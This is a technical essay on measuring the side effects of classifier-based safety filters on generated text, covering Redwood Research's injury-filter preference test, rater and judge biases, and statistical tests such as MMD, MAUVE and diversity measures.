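The researchers needed a measure of quality to find out how strict the filter could be. Contractors read a prompt with two completions and chose the better one, rather than marking each sentence on a scale, which different raters tend to use differently. In Redwood Research's early account of the project, "better" meant more coherent, more reasonable and closer to the story's theme.

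The preference score, Q, is the share of comparisons that the filtered system wins, with a tie counted as half a win:

Q = P(filtered wins) + ½ × P(tie), averaged over prompts.

At 50%, raters have no overall preference. At 0%, they prefer the unfiltered sentence every time.

The researchers wanted to know Q for several classifiers and many thresholds. Collecting new ratings each time would have been slow, so they collected one set of comparisons and reused it. The unfiltered generator wrote between 4 and 100 pairs of completions for each prompt, with more pairs for prompts on which the classifier accepted few completions. Contractors judged every pair. To estimate Q for a given threshold, the researchers took only the completions that the filter would have accepted and calculated how many of their comparisons those completions had won.

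Suppose a prompt has four pairs of completions, and the filter would accept both completions in one pair and one completion in each of the other three. The pair with two accepted completions always adds one win and one loss. If the accepted completions won only one of the other three comparisons, two of the five accepted completions won, for a score of 40%. A stricter threshold would accept fewer of the same eight completions, and the researchers could recalculate the score without asking the contractors for new judgments. A prompt with no accepted completions scored zero.

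The threshold for each classifier was the lowest one that kept the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for Q above 48%. This rule allows a small loss of quality. With less data, the interval is wider, so the estimate of Q has to be higher to meet the rule.

The researchers ran a final test of the chosen thresholds on new text. For each classifier, they took 5,000 random prompts, generated one filtered and one unfiltered completion per prompt, and scored the pairs.

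- If the filter had accepted nothing after 100 attempts, the filtered system lost.
- If the filter would also have accepted the unfiltered completion, the pair counted as a tie, and nobody read it.
- Contractors judged all the other pairs. They could answer "Equally Good" or "Equally Bad", but only if they truly couldn't decide.

The four classifiers scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, with margins of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Ziegler and colleagues had picked the thresholds to give a score of about 49%, so they describe this test as only a check that they had done so correctly. The scores are therefore not independent evidence that strict filtering is harmless. The more informative result is how strict the thresholds could be before the score reached the limit.

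### Most of the comparisons were automatic ties

In Redwood Research's early account, Buck Shlegeris explains that raters didn't need to see pairs in which the filter accepts both completions, because either one was equally likely to be the filtered system's output. The filtered system must therefore win half of these comparisons on average, and asking people to judge them would only add noise. If raters had judged all 5,000 pairs and seldom called a tie, the margin of error would have been about 1.4 points, twice the actual one.

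The automatic ties do make the score harder to interpret. The filter rejected about 30% of random completions, so raters judged only about 1,500 of the 5,000 pairs, and the other 70% counted as exactly 50%. Let w be the filtered system's score on the judged pairs. For the classifier without adversarial training,

0.493 = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × w,

which gives w = 47.7%. Ziegler and colleagues don't report this figure, which is a calculation from their rounded rejection rate. The table gives the same calculation for all four classifiers.

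| Examples added to the training data | Published score | Prompts with no accepted completion | Calculated score on judged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% ± 0.71 | 4 | 47.7% |
| Hand-written | 49.6% ± 0.72 | 3 | 48.7% |
| Hand-written and paraphrased | 49.2% ± 0.73 | 9 | 47.3% |
| All of these and tool-assisted | 49.4% ± 0.67 | 13 | 48.0% |

The last column includes the few automatic losses, which make little difference. Its margins of error are more than three times as wide as the published ones. The range for the 47.7% figure is about 45% to 50%, so the raters may have had no preference or may have favoured the unfiltered sentence by 55 to 45.

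Even a strong preference for the unfiltered text would have looked modest in the published score, Q. If raters had chosen the unfiltered sentence in every pair they saw, Q would still have been 35%. Q cannot fall below Z/2, where Z is the average acceptance rate, unless the filter sometimes finds nothing to accept. With that same exception, a filter that rejects 4% of completions cannot score below 48%, even if every sentence it rejects is better than the replacement.

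Averaging over all outputs is reasonable if the question is how often users get a worse sentence, since a filter that rarely intervenes can rarely make one worse. But it makes the score nearly useless for studying filters that act on very few outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of traffic. If a system redrew that share of its replies, its score would be within 0.025 percentage points of 50%, whatever the filter rejected.

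Some of the small loss that Redwood measured may have been unavoidable. In about 120 of the 1,500 judged pairs, the unfiltered sentence would have contained an injury, which the filter was supposed to remove. If raters preferred the sentence with the injury in nearly four fifths of those pairs, because an injury suited the scene, that alone would explain a score of 47.7%. In that case, the harmless sentences that the filter rejected would have been on average no better or worse than their replacements.

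### The score measures only one feature

Every completion has some chance of winning against a random completion from the unfiltered generator. This win rate is a feature of the completion, like its length or its subject, and the preference score is the average win rate of the filtered outputs. The formula for the shift in any feature therefore applies:

Q − ½ = Cov(win rate, acceptance) / Z.

If acceptance is unrelated to the win rate, Q stays at 50%, however closely acceptance is related to subject, dialect or style.

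Suppose all 100 continuations in the battle-scene example are equally good. Each then has a win rate of 50%, and so does any mixture of them. A perfect filter therefore scores 50%, as do the filter that rejects 12 of the 17 harmless battle scenes and the filter that rejects all 17. A system that gave every user the same continuation would also score 50%. If raters reliably preferred that continuation to the other 99, the system would win nearly every comparison despite having no variety.

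More raters would only measure the 50% more precisely. Someone who reads one pair at a time can't tell that a subject used to appear in 17% of stories and now appears in 6%. A rater who read hundreds of pairs might notice, but the form has no place to record it.

Averaging can also hide a loss that some readers would care about. Suppose 20% of a generator's continuations are fights, and filtering reduces this to 6.25%. Half of the raters prefer any fight to anything else, and the other half have the opposite preference. Neither group has a preference between two continuations of the same kind. The filtered system scores 43% with the first group and 57% with the second, so its overall score is exactly 50%, even though readers who like fights now get less than a third as many.

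Raters often disagree in this way when they judge fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when raters agree little more often than chance, the majority's choice depends heavily on who took part. It recommends studying how preferences differ among raters instead of reducing them to one win rate. In the example, this would reveal the two groups, but only if each rater had made enough judgements.

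The average also combines different kinds of text. A score of 47.7% on the judged pairs could mean that almost every replacement was very slightly worse, or that raters were indifferent in 90% of the pairs and preferred the original 73% of the time in the rest. The second pattern might occur because the filter handles a single subject badly.

### Easy prompts and short outputs

A preference test can also miss the change if few of its prompts are likely to lead to an injury. According to Shlegeris, less than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with one, because most fiction isn't fight scenes. A test on random prompts therefore mostly measures whether the filter preserves quality where this should be extremely easy. He mentions the alternative of using excerpts that did continue with an injury in the original story, which he says would lead to a different version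 of the problem.

If 1% of the prompts are risky and the filtered system loses every comparison on them, its overall score falls by only half a percentage point, which is less than the margin of error in Redwood's final test. Shlegeris expected low quality on prompts with no realistic harmless continuation, but thought the average would not suffer much if such prompts were rare.

That makes sense for a product whose users send random excerpts. It is less reassuring for someone who writes war stories, whose prompts might nearly all be difficult. The filtered system would score 49.3% overall if it scored 50% on nine tenths of the prompts and 43% on the remaining tenth. Ziegler and colleagues don't report separate scores for prompts with low acceptance rates, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

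The completions were also very short, each a single sentence of at most 32 tokens, and raters compared them without seeing what came next. Raters could not have noticed changes that build up over a long story, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that longer stories might lose more quality.

### Raters may prefer typical text

So far we have assumed that raters have no preference between ordinary and unusual text. If they prefer ordinary text, a filter could raise the output's preference score by making it blander.

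Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give evidence of such a preference, which they call typicality bias. They used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated for both correctness and overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. To measure how typical each answer was, they calculated its average log probability per token under a base model. They then fitted the equation

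rating = true quality + α × log probability + noise,

with correctness standing in for true quality. A positive α means that, of two equally correct answers, people tend to give the more typical one a higher rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either result.

Zhang and colleagues relate this bias toward typical text to findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and tend to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful and better. The bias would matter most where many answers are equally good, as in jokes and stories, because typicality then decides which one people prefer.

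If α applies to the log probability per token in nats, as the description suggests, an answer that is more probable by 0.2 nats per token would win about 53% of comparisons with an equally good one. If the sentences Redwood's filter accepted were also more typical than the ones it rejected by 0.2 nats per token, and Redwood's raters had the same bias, this would have added about 0.9 points to the overall score, enough to hide a real loss about as large as the one Redwood measured. Nobody has published a comparison of how typical the accepted and rejected sentences were, which would show whether this happened.

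Some of what looks like bias toward probable text may be a sound judgement of quality, because two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The bias also may not carry over from HelpSteer, where people rated an assistant's answers one by one, to Redwood's test, where contractors chose between two sentences of fiction. Even if it does, a filter benefits only if it rejects unusual text more often than typical text. A filter that mostly rejected clichés about sword fights would be at a disadvantage.

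Many developers now use models instead of people as judges, which raises the same question. A common choice is a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten such models scored single words as answers to short questions. All ten tended to give common words higher scores when the question asked for the "best" thing, and seven did so when it asked for the "worst" thing. Positive words are more common in English, but the effect remained after adjusting for how positive each word was. The paper suggests that the reward models may have inherited some of this tendency from their base models, rather than learning all of it from human raters. These results are for single words, so they may not apply to judgements of whole stories.

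The evidence on general-purpose models as judges is mixed. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) cite two earlier studies. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that model judges gave predictable text higher scores than people did, and Tutone and colleagues (2026) found that a judge preferred a style typical of AI to the less predictable writing of humans. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant causes this preference. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and at each stage of training had the models judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

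Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their judgements. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point when the judges were asked which story was better. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it could not rule out growth of up to about five points for the story pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 judges slightly preferred predictable stories at every stage, including before assistant training, while the estimates for the Zephyr judges mostly favoured the less predictable ones.

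Other biases in these judges would distort a test of a filter more. Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. If a filter shortened the output, as in the battle-scene example, a judge that favoured long stories would mark it down regardless of quality. The wording of the question also affected the results. When asked which story was more "creative", one Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. All the judges could tell the two apart when asked which was "better".

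*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also found that model judges strongly favoured stories from models that reason before they write. The judges may have been responding to surface features such as sentence length.

Votes on live systems can depend on more than the content of the answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares answers from different language models, and lists several other influences on the votes. Voters can give too much weight to the opening lines, so they may overlook a change later in the text. They may also see a fast answer as more fluent or reliable. A system that uses rejection sampling takes longer whenever it has to redraw, and could lose votes for that delay alone. This bias would make the filter look worse than its text deserves, so not every bias in a preference test hides side effects.

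### A chain of near-ties

In the early account, Shlegeris called being better almost half of the time "kind of badly behaved". The problem is that preferences between systems need not be transitive, so raters can prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A.

This can happen even if every rater agrees about the quality of every sentence. Suppose each of three systems writes one of three sentences with equal probability, and raters always choose the sentence with the higher quality mark.

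| System | Quality marks of its three sentences |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. A developer who starts with C could replace it with B and then replace B with A. Each new version would score 56% against the one before and look like an improvement, but A would score only 44% against the original, C.

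Small losses can also add up without such a cycle. Suppose each new version of a system scores 49% against the previous one, a result most developers would accept. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in every version, the tenth new version scores about 40% against the original and the twentieth about 31%. Changes of subject can accumulate without affecting the score at all. If all the texts are equally good, every version scores 50% against every other, even as repeated filtering and retraining remove battle scenes from the output.

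Shlegeris thought that the bad behaviour was not a problem for his project, because Redwood would always compare its filters with the same unfiltered generator. This is a good answer to the problem of chains. Any version that had drifted to 40% would get that score directly, however gradual the decline had been. A fixed baseline still doesn't show which of two filtered systems raters would prefer, so the classifier that scored 49.6% wouldn't necessarily beat the one that scored 49.2%. (The difference between those two is also within the margin of error.)

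This protection lasts only as long as the baseline stays the same. Redwood planned to train a new generator to imitate the filtered system. A developer who did this and then tested the next filter against the new generator would start a chain of comparisons with changing baselines. Even a fixed baseline doesn't help detect changes in subject matter, since the comparison with the original generator stays at 50% in the battle-scene example.

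### Rating one text at a time

Asking people to rate each text separately avoids the problem of intransitive preferences, because the systems can be ranked by their average ratings, but it can still miss large changes. Welbl and colleagues asked people whether each continuation was comprehensible, grammatical, and consistent with its prompt in topic and style, with "yes", "somewhat" and "no" as the possible answers. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per system. The table gives the average ratings for four of the eight systems, where 1 is the best possible rating.

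| System | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Output filter | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Steering during generation | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

No system differed from the unfiltered generator by more than four points on any question. The largest difference favoured the steering method, whose continuations were more consistent with their prompts. The output filter alone changed each rating by at most one point.

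The generator with the strictest training-data filter did much worse on other measurements. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a long passage from the rest of it, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model less than a third of its size scored 41.9%. The filtered generator's loss on ordinary web text was about as high as the smaller model's, and loss rose more on text about women and on tweets in African American English. Yet people found its writing almost as comprehensible as without the filter, and just as grammatical.

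A pairwise preference test can miss the change largely because of the questions raters answer. The unfiltered generator already scored 98% for grammar and comprehensibility, so these ratings could hardly detect anything short of a breakdown in the writing. A filtered generator can also write good sentences about the subjects it still covers well, and nobody asked the raters which subjects were missing.

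These results show that people can give two very different systems nearly the same ratings. They don't establish that the output filter had a similar hidden effect, because the filter left the generator's abilities intact.

### What a good preference score rules out

The injury filter's test serves its intended purpose. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to check that avoiding injuries would not ruin the system's ordinary performance, which they defined as the quality of a single continuation. For all four classifiers, the lower end of the confidence interval was at least 48.4%. Even at that level, the filtered sentence would win about 45% of the judged comparisons. On random prompts, the test therefore rules out frequent clumsy or irrelevant replacements, which people might have expected because the filter discarded more than half of what the generator proposed.

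A pairwise test can also detect more than Redwood's did if it uses different prompts and questions. Xu and colleagues found the loss of quality after prompts in African American English because they chose half of their prompts from that dialect and asked separately about topic, fluency and style. If they had asked only about overall quality and averaged the answers over random tweets, the loss would probably have looked smaller. Even the more specific questions concern one continuation at a time, so the answers would not show how often a subject or dialect appears across many outputs.

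Ziegler and colleagues warned that the small loss of quality might be particular to their task and to how they defined quality. They thought it should often be possible to reject half of a generator's outputs without seriously harming quality, provided that safety and quality don't strongly conflict, but they did not expect every important task to be as easy as theirs. A story can usually continue in many acceptable ways, so a replacement is easy to find. A question about the safe dose of a medicine has far fewer good answers, and if the classifier rejects those, sampling again may only produce a worse one.

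## Which statistics can detect a change across many outputs?

Researchers often check a filtered model by its loss on existing text. Loss, like a preference score, is an average over separate texts, so it can miss the disappearance of a whole subject. Detecting that a subject has become rarer usually requires comparing a collection of outputs from the filtered system with one from the unfiltered generator.

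### Why loss barely registers a missing subject

The limit that Welbl and colleagues proved for the rise in loss, −ln(ε)/n per token, follows from the formula for the filtered distribution. For a text y of n tokens,

q(y) = p(y) a(y) / Z.

Since Z is at most 1, dividing by it cannot make the result smaller, and a(y) is at least ε, the filter's minimum acceptance probability. Therefore q(y) ≥ ε p(y). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by n gives

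−ln q(y)/n ≤ −ln p(y)/n − ln(ε)/n.

The left side is the filtered system's loss per token, and the first term on the right is the generator's.

This is why the limit was only 0.018 nats per token in the earlier example, where the filter removed practically every text about female actors. The filter lowers the log-probability of such a text by at most 18.4 nats in total, and the per-token loss averages this over 1,000 tokens. If ε is exactly zero, the loss on rejected text is infinite, which is no more useful for measuring the size of the change.

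Welbl and colleagues also estimated the increase in loss for Wikipedia sentences about different groups. Their figures are upper limits because they omit the division by Z, which would lower the loss. The table gives nats per token for four of the six groups.

| Filter | Male actors | Female actors | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
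| Threshold 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

For best-of-4, loss increased by 0.09 to 0.13 across the six groups, which looks small and similar between groups. The threshold filters used an ε of 10⁻⁸, so each rejected sentence added 18.4 nats to the total loss. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, an increase of 0.30 per token would mean that the strictest filter rejected about 41% of the sentences about female actors. Welbl and colleagues advise treating a large increase in loss as a sign of bias, but not treating a small increase as a sign that there is no bias.

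### How well could an ideal judge do?

Suppose a judge receives one output, which is equally likely to come from the filtered system or the unfiltered generator, and has to guess which. The best possible judge knows exactly which outputs the filter rejects. It answers "unfiltered" when it sees one of those and "filtered" otherwise. This is always right for filtered outputs, and right for unfiltered ones with probability 1 − Z. The accuracy is therefore

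½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − Z) = ½ + (1 − Z)/2.

At an acceptance rate of 0.8, a judge who sees one output, equally likely to come from either system, can identify its source at most 60% of the time. The judge can do no better than attribute every accepted output to the filtered system, because an accepted output is always more likely to have come from there. The limit is the same if the judge sees one output from each system side by side. In 20% of the pairs, the filter would reject the unfiltered output, so the judge can identify it. In the other 80%, the judge can only guess.

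The formula is another way of writing the total variation distance, so it gives the same 60% whether the filter rejects harmless text at random or removes a whole subject. Part of the difference comes from banned outputs, which the filter is supposed to remove. Deleting these from the unfiltered collection first gives a fairer test for side effects. In the battle-scene example, this leaves 97 harmless continuations, of which the filter accepts 80, and the ceiling drops to 58.8%.

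An accuracy so close to 50% may suggest that the change is undetectable, but a small advantage becomes clear over enough guesses.

### Counting a feature

The simplest method is to choose a feature, such as a subject or a dialect, and count how often it appears in each collection. The number of outputs needed depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, detecting a change from a share p to a share q takes about

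n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

outputs from each system. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers come from the normal curve.)

Detecting the fall in harmless battle scenes from 17% to 6.25% takes about 135 outputs per group, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. A test with a few hundred outputs can therefore detect a large change in a common subject but has little chance of detecting that a rare dialect has become half as frequent.

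Testing many features requires even more outputs. If we test 100 subjects at the 5% level and none has changed, about five will still appear to have changed. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the 100 tests solves this problem, but raises the number of outputs needed from 135 to about 320.

Counting a feature also requires someone to have thought of it and labelled it correctly. The more general tests below do not need a list of features, but each depends on some other choice about which differences matter.

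### Why the comparison should stay within each prompt

Changes on different prompts can cancel out when outputs are pooled. Suppose a filter lowers the share of battle scenes from 40% to 20% on one prompt. On another prompt, about a field hospital, it mostly rejects surgery scenes, so the share of battle scenes rises from 20% to 40%. If the pool contains equal numbers of outputs from each prompt, the overall share is 30% before and after filtering, even though the stories changed a lot on both prompts.

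Pooling also adds noise. Suppose battle scenes make up 85% of the outputs on a fifth of the prompts and never appear on the rest, which gives the same 17% overall. Filtering lowers the 85% to 31.25%, or 6.25% overall. A tester can detect this with about 12 outputs per system from the affected prompts, or 60 if they don't know which prompts are affected and sample all prompts equally. A pooled count needs 135, because differences between prompts are counted as random variation.

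The filtered and unfiltered systems should each answer the same prompts several times. A test that shuffles the labels "filtered" and "unfiltered" should shuffle them only among outputs for the same prompt.

### Training a classifier to tell the outputs apart

A two-sample test checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a version that uses a classifier.

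1. Collect equal numbers of outputs from the two systems and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the outputs set aside.
5. Calculate how often pure guessing would do as well.

A classifier that guesses at random on m test outputs has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a classifier that reached the 60% ceiling would need about 150 test outputs for 80% power. A classifier that could only recognise harmless battle scenes would reach 55.4% and need about 530, compared with 270 in total for a direct count. Part of that gap arises because the formula treats every guess as a coin toss, which overstates the noise when the classifier gives the same answer for most outputs.

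*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two weaknesses of the method. The outputs used to train the classifier cannot be reused in the test, and accuracy discards information about confidence, since a correct guess counts the same whether the classifier gave it a probability of nearly 100% or just over 50%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on papers from a machine-learning conference. With 216 test examples, a small neural network distinguished papers on deep learning from papers on Bayesian methods in every trial. When both collections contained only Bayesian papers, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials. Two research fields are much easier to tell apart than a language model's outputs before and after filtering.

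The outputs may still differ when the classifier's accuracy is 50%, since it may be too simple to detect the difference. A more flexible classifier can learn subtler patterns, but it needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

Giving the classifier each prompt along with its output lets it compare outputs within prompts. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) also covers the case where the two systems received different mixtures of prompts. It estimates how much more common each prompt was in one collection than in the other and weights the outputs to compensate.

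### Measuring similarity within and between the collections

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a fixed measure of similarity between two texts, called a kernel, instead of a trained classifier. It adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are unfiltered outputs, z and z′ are filtered ones, and k is the kernel. (Some texts use the square root of this quantity.) The result is zero if the collections have the same distribution. To judge whether a positive value is due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels many times and recalculates it.

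The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If it gives 1 to two texts on the same subject and 0 to any other pair, and there are only two subjects, MMD equals 2(p − q)², which is 0.023 for the harmless battle scenes. This kernel would miss any change of style within a subject. A kernel that gives 1 only to identical texts can in principle detect every difference, but two long texts are almost never identical, so it detects nothing with realistic samples.

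*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to open models were running them unaltered. Its kernel counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token, but is 0 for outputs from different prompts, so the test only compares outputs within a prompt. On 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, with an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save computation).

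They then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. One of these, Perplexity, seemed to produce less varied text. In the examples they printed, it continued a passage about a book of interviews in nearly the same words each time, while the original model gave different publishers and years. Someone studying a filter would want to find this kind of change.

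Gao and colleagues' kernel is less suited to finding missing subjects because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. The average similarity at a position is the sum of the products of the two collections' token frequencies there, so two collections with the same frequencies at every position would have an MMD of zero even if they combined the words differently. When a rare subject disappears, the token frequencies at any one position may barely change.

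*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less reliable. The test's power to detect quantization of a smaller model stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. Anyone testing a filter should therefore run both systems on the same software, and first compare two unfiltered collections to measure how much they differ.

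*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, that needs only one output per prompt from the system being tested. They draw about 100 completions from a reference model and rank the system's output among them by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the two systems are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test could show that a filter favours typical text, but not that it replaces battle scenes with equally probable scenes of feasting.

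### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE, the best-known measure of this kind for generated text, to compare machine-written text with human text. It can also compare filtered with unfiltered outputs, and it works in four steps.

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings from both collections into groups, often several hundred.
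3. For each collection, the program counts the share of texts in every group, which gives two histograms, P and Q.
4. It mixes the histograms in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates the KL divergence of P and of Q from each mixture.

MAUVE is the area under the curve of e^(−5·KL(Q||R)) plotted against e^(−5·KL(P||R)) as λ varies. It is 1 when the histograms are identical and close to 0 when they barely overlap.

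MAUVE can stay high even when one subject's share of the outputs changes a lot. Suppose the clustering puts all the harmless battle scenes in one group and everything else in another. If the share of harmless battle scenes falls from 17% to 6.25%, MAUVE is still about 0.99. Pillutla and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of different sizes with human text and got scores from 0.878 to 0.940 with their preferred sampling method. A developer used to such scores would take 0.99 to mean that nothing had changed.

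Comparing clusters can also miss differences between texts. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove that the KL divergence between the clusters can never exceed the divergence between the texts, because it ignores all differences within a cluster. They found that reordering a text's sentences noticeably affected its cluster, but removing every "a", "an" and "the" made little difference. An embedding this insensitive to surface features might also miss differences in dialect.

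MAUVE estimates depend on sample size. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that with the usual number of clusters, one for every ten texts, the score had not stabilized even at 5,000 texts. This is compatible with Pillutla and colleagues' finding that changing the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 hardly mattered, because they were checking whether MAUVE still ranked the same systems in the same order, and those systems differed greatly. Every score can change while the ranking stays the same, so a stable ranking is little help in deciding whether a score of 0.97 indicates a real change.

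Some MAUVE studies pool outputs across prompts instead of comparing them within each prompt. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), for example, draws one model reply for each context and compares the pooled replies with human ones. The score describes the whole collection, so it could miss changes that cancel out between contexts.

### The choice of embedding

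The choice of embedding model can matter more than the choice of distance measure. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) compared several measures on diffusion language models, which revise many words in parallel instead of writing one at a time, using 1,024 texts from each system. MAUVE, MMD and two other distances ranked the systems almost identically when the embedding model was fixed, but changing the embedding model moved one system from second place to ninth.

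Some embeddings mainly reflect a property that has little to do with the question, such as length. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, split real messages from the same source into a short half and a long half, and MAUVE between the halves was only 0.060. A filter that slightly shortened the outputs could lower such a score without changing their subjects.

A measure can also miss a change because of where it occurs in a text. MAUVE commonly uses the embedding that GPT-2 computes at the last token. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words near the beginning with random ones, MAUVE didn't detect the damage. Their own measure, SOL, uses the embeddings at every position. They also compared both measures with human rankings of how human-like the text from eight systems was. With the same GPT-2 embeddings, the correlation with the human rankings was 0.857 for MAUVE and 0.881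 for SOL. Using a newer embedding model raised SOL's correlation to 0.952, a larger gain than switching from MAUVE to SOL.

None of these comparisons involved a safety filter, and a measure's agreement with human rankings of quality is a poor guide to whether it can detect a missing subject. Franca and Tong recommend combining measures that represent text in different ways. A distance calculated from embeddings can understate the true difference between two distributions but not overstate it, so if one embedding shows a difference too large to be chance, the difference is real, even if another embedding shows nothing.

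### Precision and recall

A single distance cannot show whether a system has lost or added something. When Kornhardt and colleagues altered a collection of world news and sports articles, SOL rose both when they removed sports articles and when they added articles on two new topics.

Precision and recall, which researchers first developed for image generators, distinguish the two cases. For a filter, precision is the share of filtered outputs that resemble something the unfiltered generator writes, and recall is the share of unfiltered outputs that resemble something the filtered system writes. Two outputs usually count as similar if their embeddings are about as close as those of near neighbours within one collection.

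A threshold filter adds no new outputs, so precision should stay close to 100% and any loss should appear in recall. If only exact matches counted, recall would equal the acceptance rate, which is 80% in the battle-scene example. But the five accepted battle scenes may be similar enough to the 12 rejected ones to keep recall near 100%. If the filter rejected all 17, recall could fall by up to 17 points. Recall is therefore better at detecting subjects that have disappeared than subjects that have become rarer.

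Franca and Tong propose a related measure that needs no embedding. They train one text compressor on each collection, then count the extra bits each compressor needs to encode text from the other collection. If a filter has removed a subject, the compressor trained on filtered text should need more bits for unfiltered text. The compressors predict each character from those just before it, so this measure may miss changes in the plot or structure of a long text.

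### Why diversity can stay the same while subjects change

Diversity measures describe one collection at a time. Three common ones work as follows.

- **Distinct n-grams:** the number of different sequences of n words, divided by the total number of such sequences.
- **Compression ratio:** the size of the collection divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety.
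- **Vendi score:** an effective number of different texts. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of texts and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. The score is 1 if all the texts are the same and equals the number of texts if none has anything in common with another.

Suppose a generator writes about battles 60% of the time and about feasts 40% of the time. A filter accepts every text about feasts but only four in nine texts about battles, so the output is now 40% battles and 60% feasts. If texts on the same subject count as identical and texts on different subjects as unrelated, the Vendi score is e^0.673, or 1.96, both before and after filtering. Distinct n-grams and the compression ratio would also stay about the same if the two subjects use equally varied language. Because these measures score each collection separately,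 they don't detect that the two subjects have swapped proportions.

Diversity scores can also be misleading when the number or length of the texts differs. A larger collection repeats more phrases, so a smaller share of its n-grams is distinct even if the system hasn't changed. A higher score isn't always an improvement, either. Dhingra points out that variety is welcome in creative writing but can be a sign of errors when a question has one right answer.

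Some diversity measures don't compare texts with each other, so they can miss repetition across texts. Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced a collection of web texts with copies of a single text. The average entropy of the words within each text stayed at about 5.44, even when all the texts were identical. Franca and Tong built a program that always writes the same meaningless list of common words. Its entropy within each text was 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real web text. A measure of overlap between texts detected this repetition, but it gave a nearly normal score to another program that wrote random words and then repeated them.

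Franca and Tong suggest checking that any proposed measure ranks such deliberately bad programs last. A developer could run a similar check before trusting a measure that shows no change after filtering. They could delete two thirds of the battle scenes from a set of unfiltered outputs and see whether the measure detects the loss.

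## How can one find out what has changed?

A two-sample test can show that filtered and unfiltered outputs differ, but not how. To find that out, one has to compare particular features, such as sentence length or how often battle scenes or a dialect appear. Outsiders can only compare what a filtered system returns with any unfiltered outputs they can obtain. The filter's operator can also log every rejected output, including the harmless ones whose removal causes the side effects.

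### Comparing accepted and rejected outputs

The simplest audit runs as follows.

1. Take a random sample of the prompts that users send. For each one, draw the same number of outputs from the unfiltered generator, say 20.
2. Run the classifier on every output and record whether it accepts. Keep the rejected outputs.
3. Have people read the rejected outputs and a sample of the accepted ones, and remove those that really are of the banned kind.
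4. Score the remaining outputs for many features, such as subject, dialect, length and tone.
5. For each prompt and feature, subtract the average over all harmless outputs from the average over the accepted ones. This estimates Cov(f, a)/Z, the shift that filtering causes. Then average the shifts over prompts.
6. Shuffle the labels "accepted" and "rejected" many times among the outputs for the same prompt, and count how often chance produces an equally large shift.
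7. Correct for the number of features tested.

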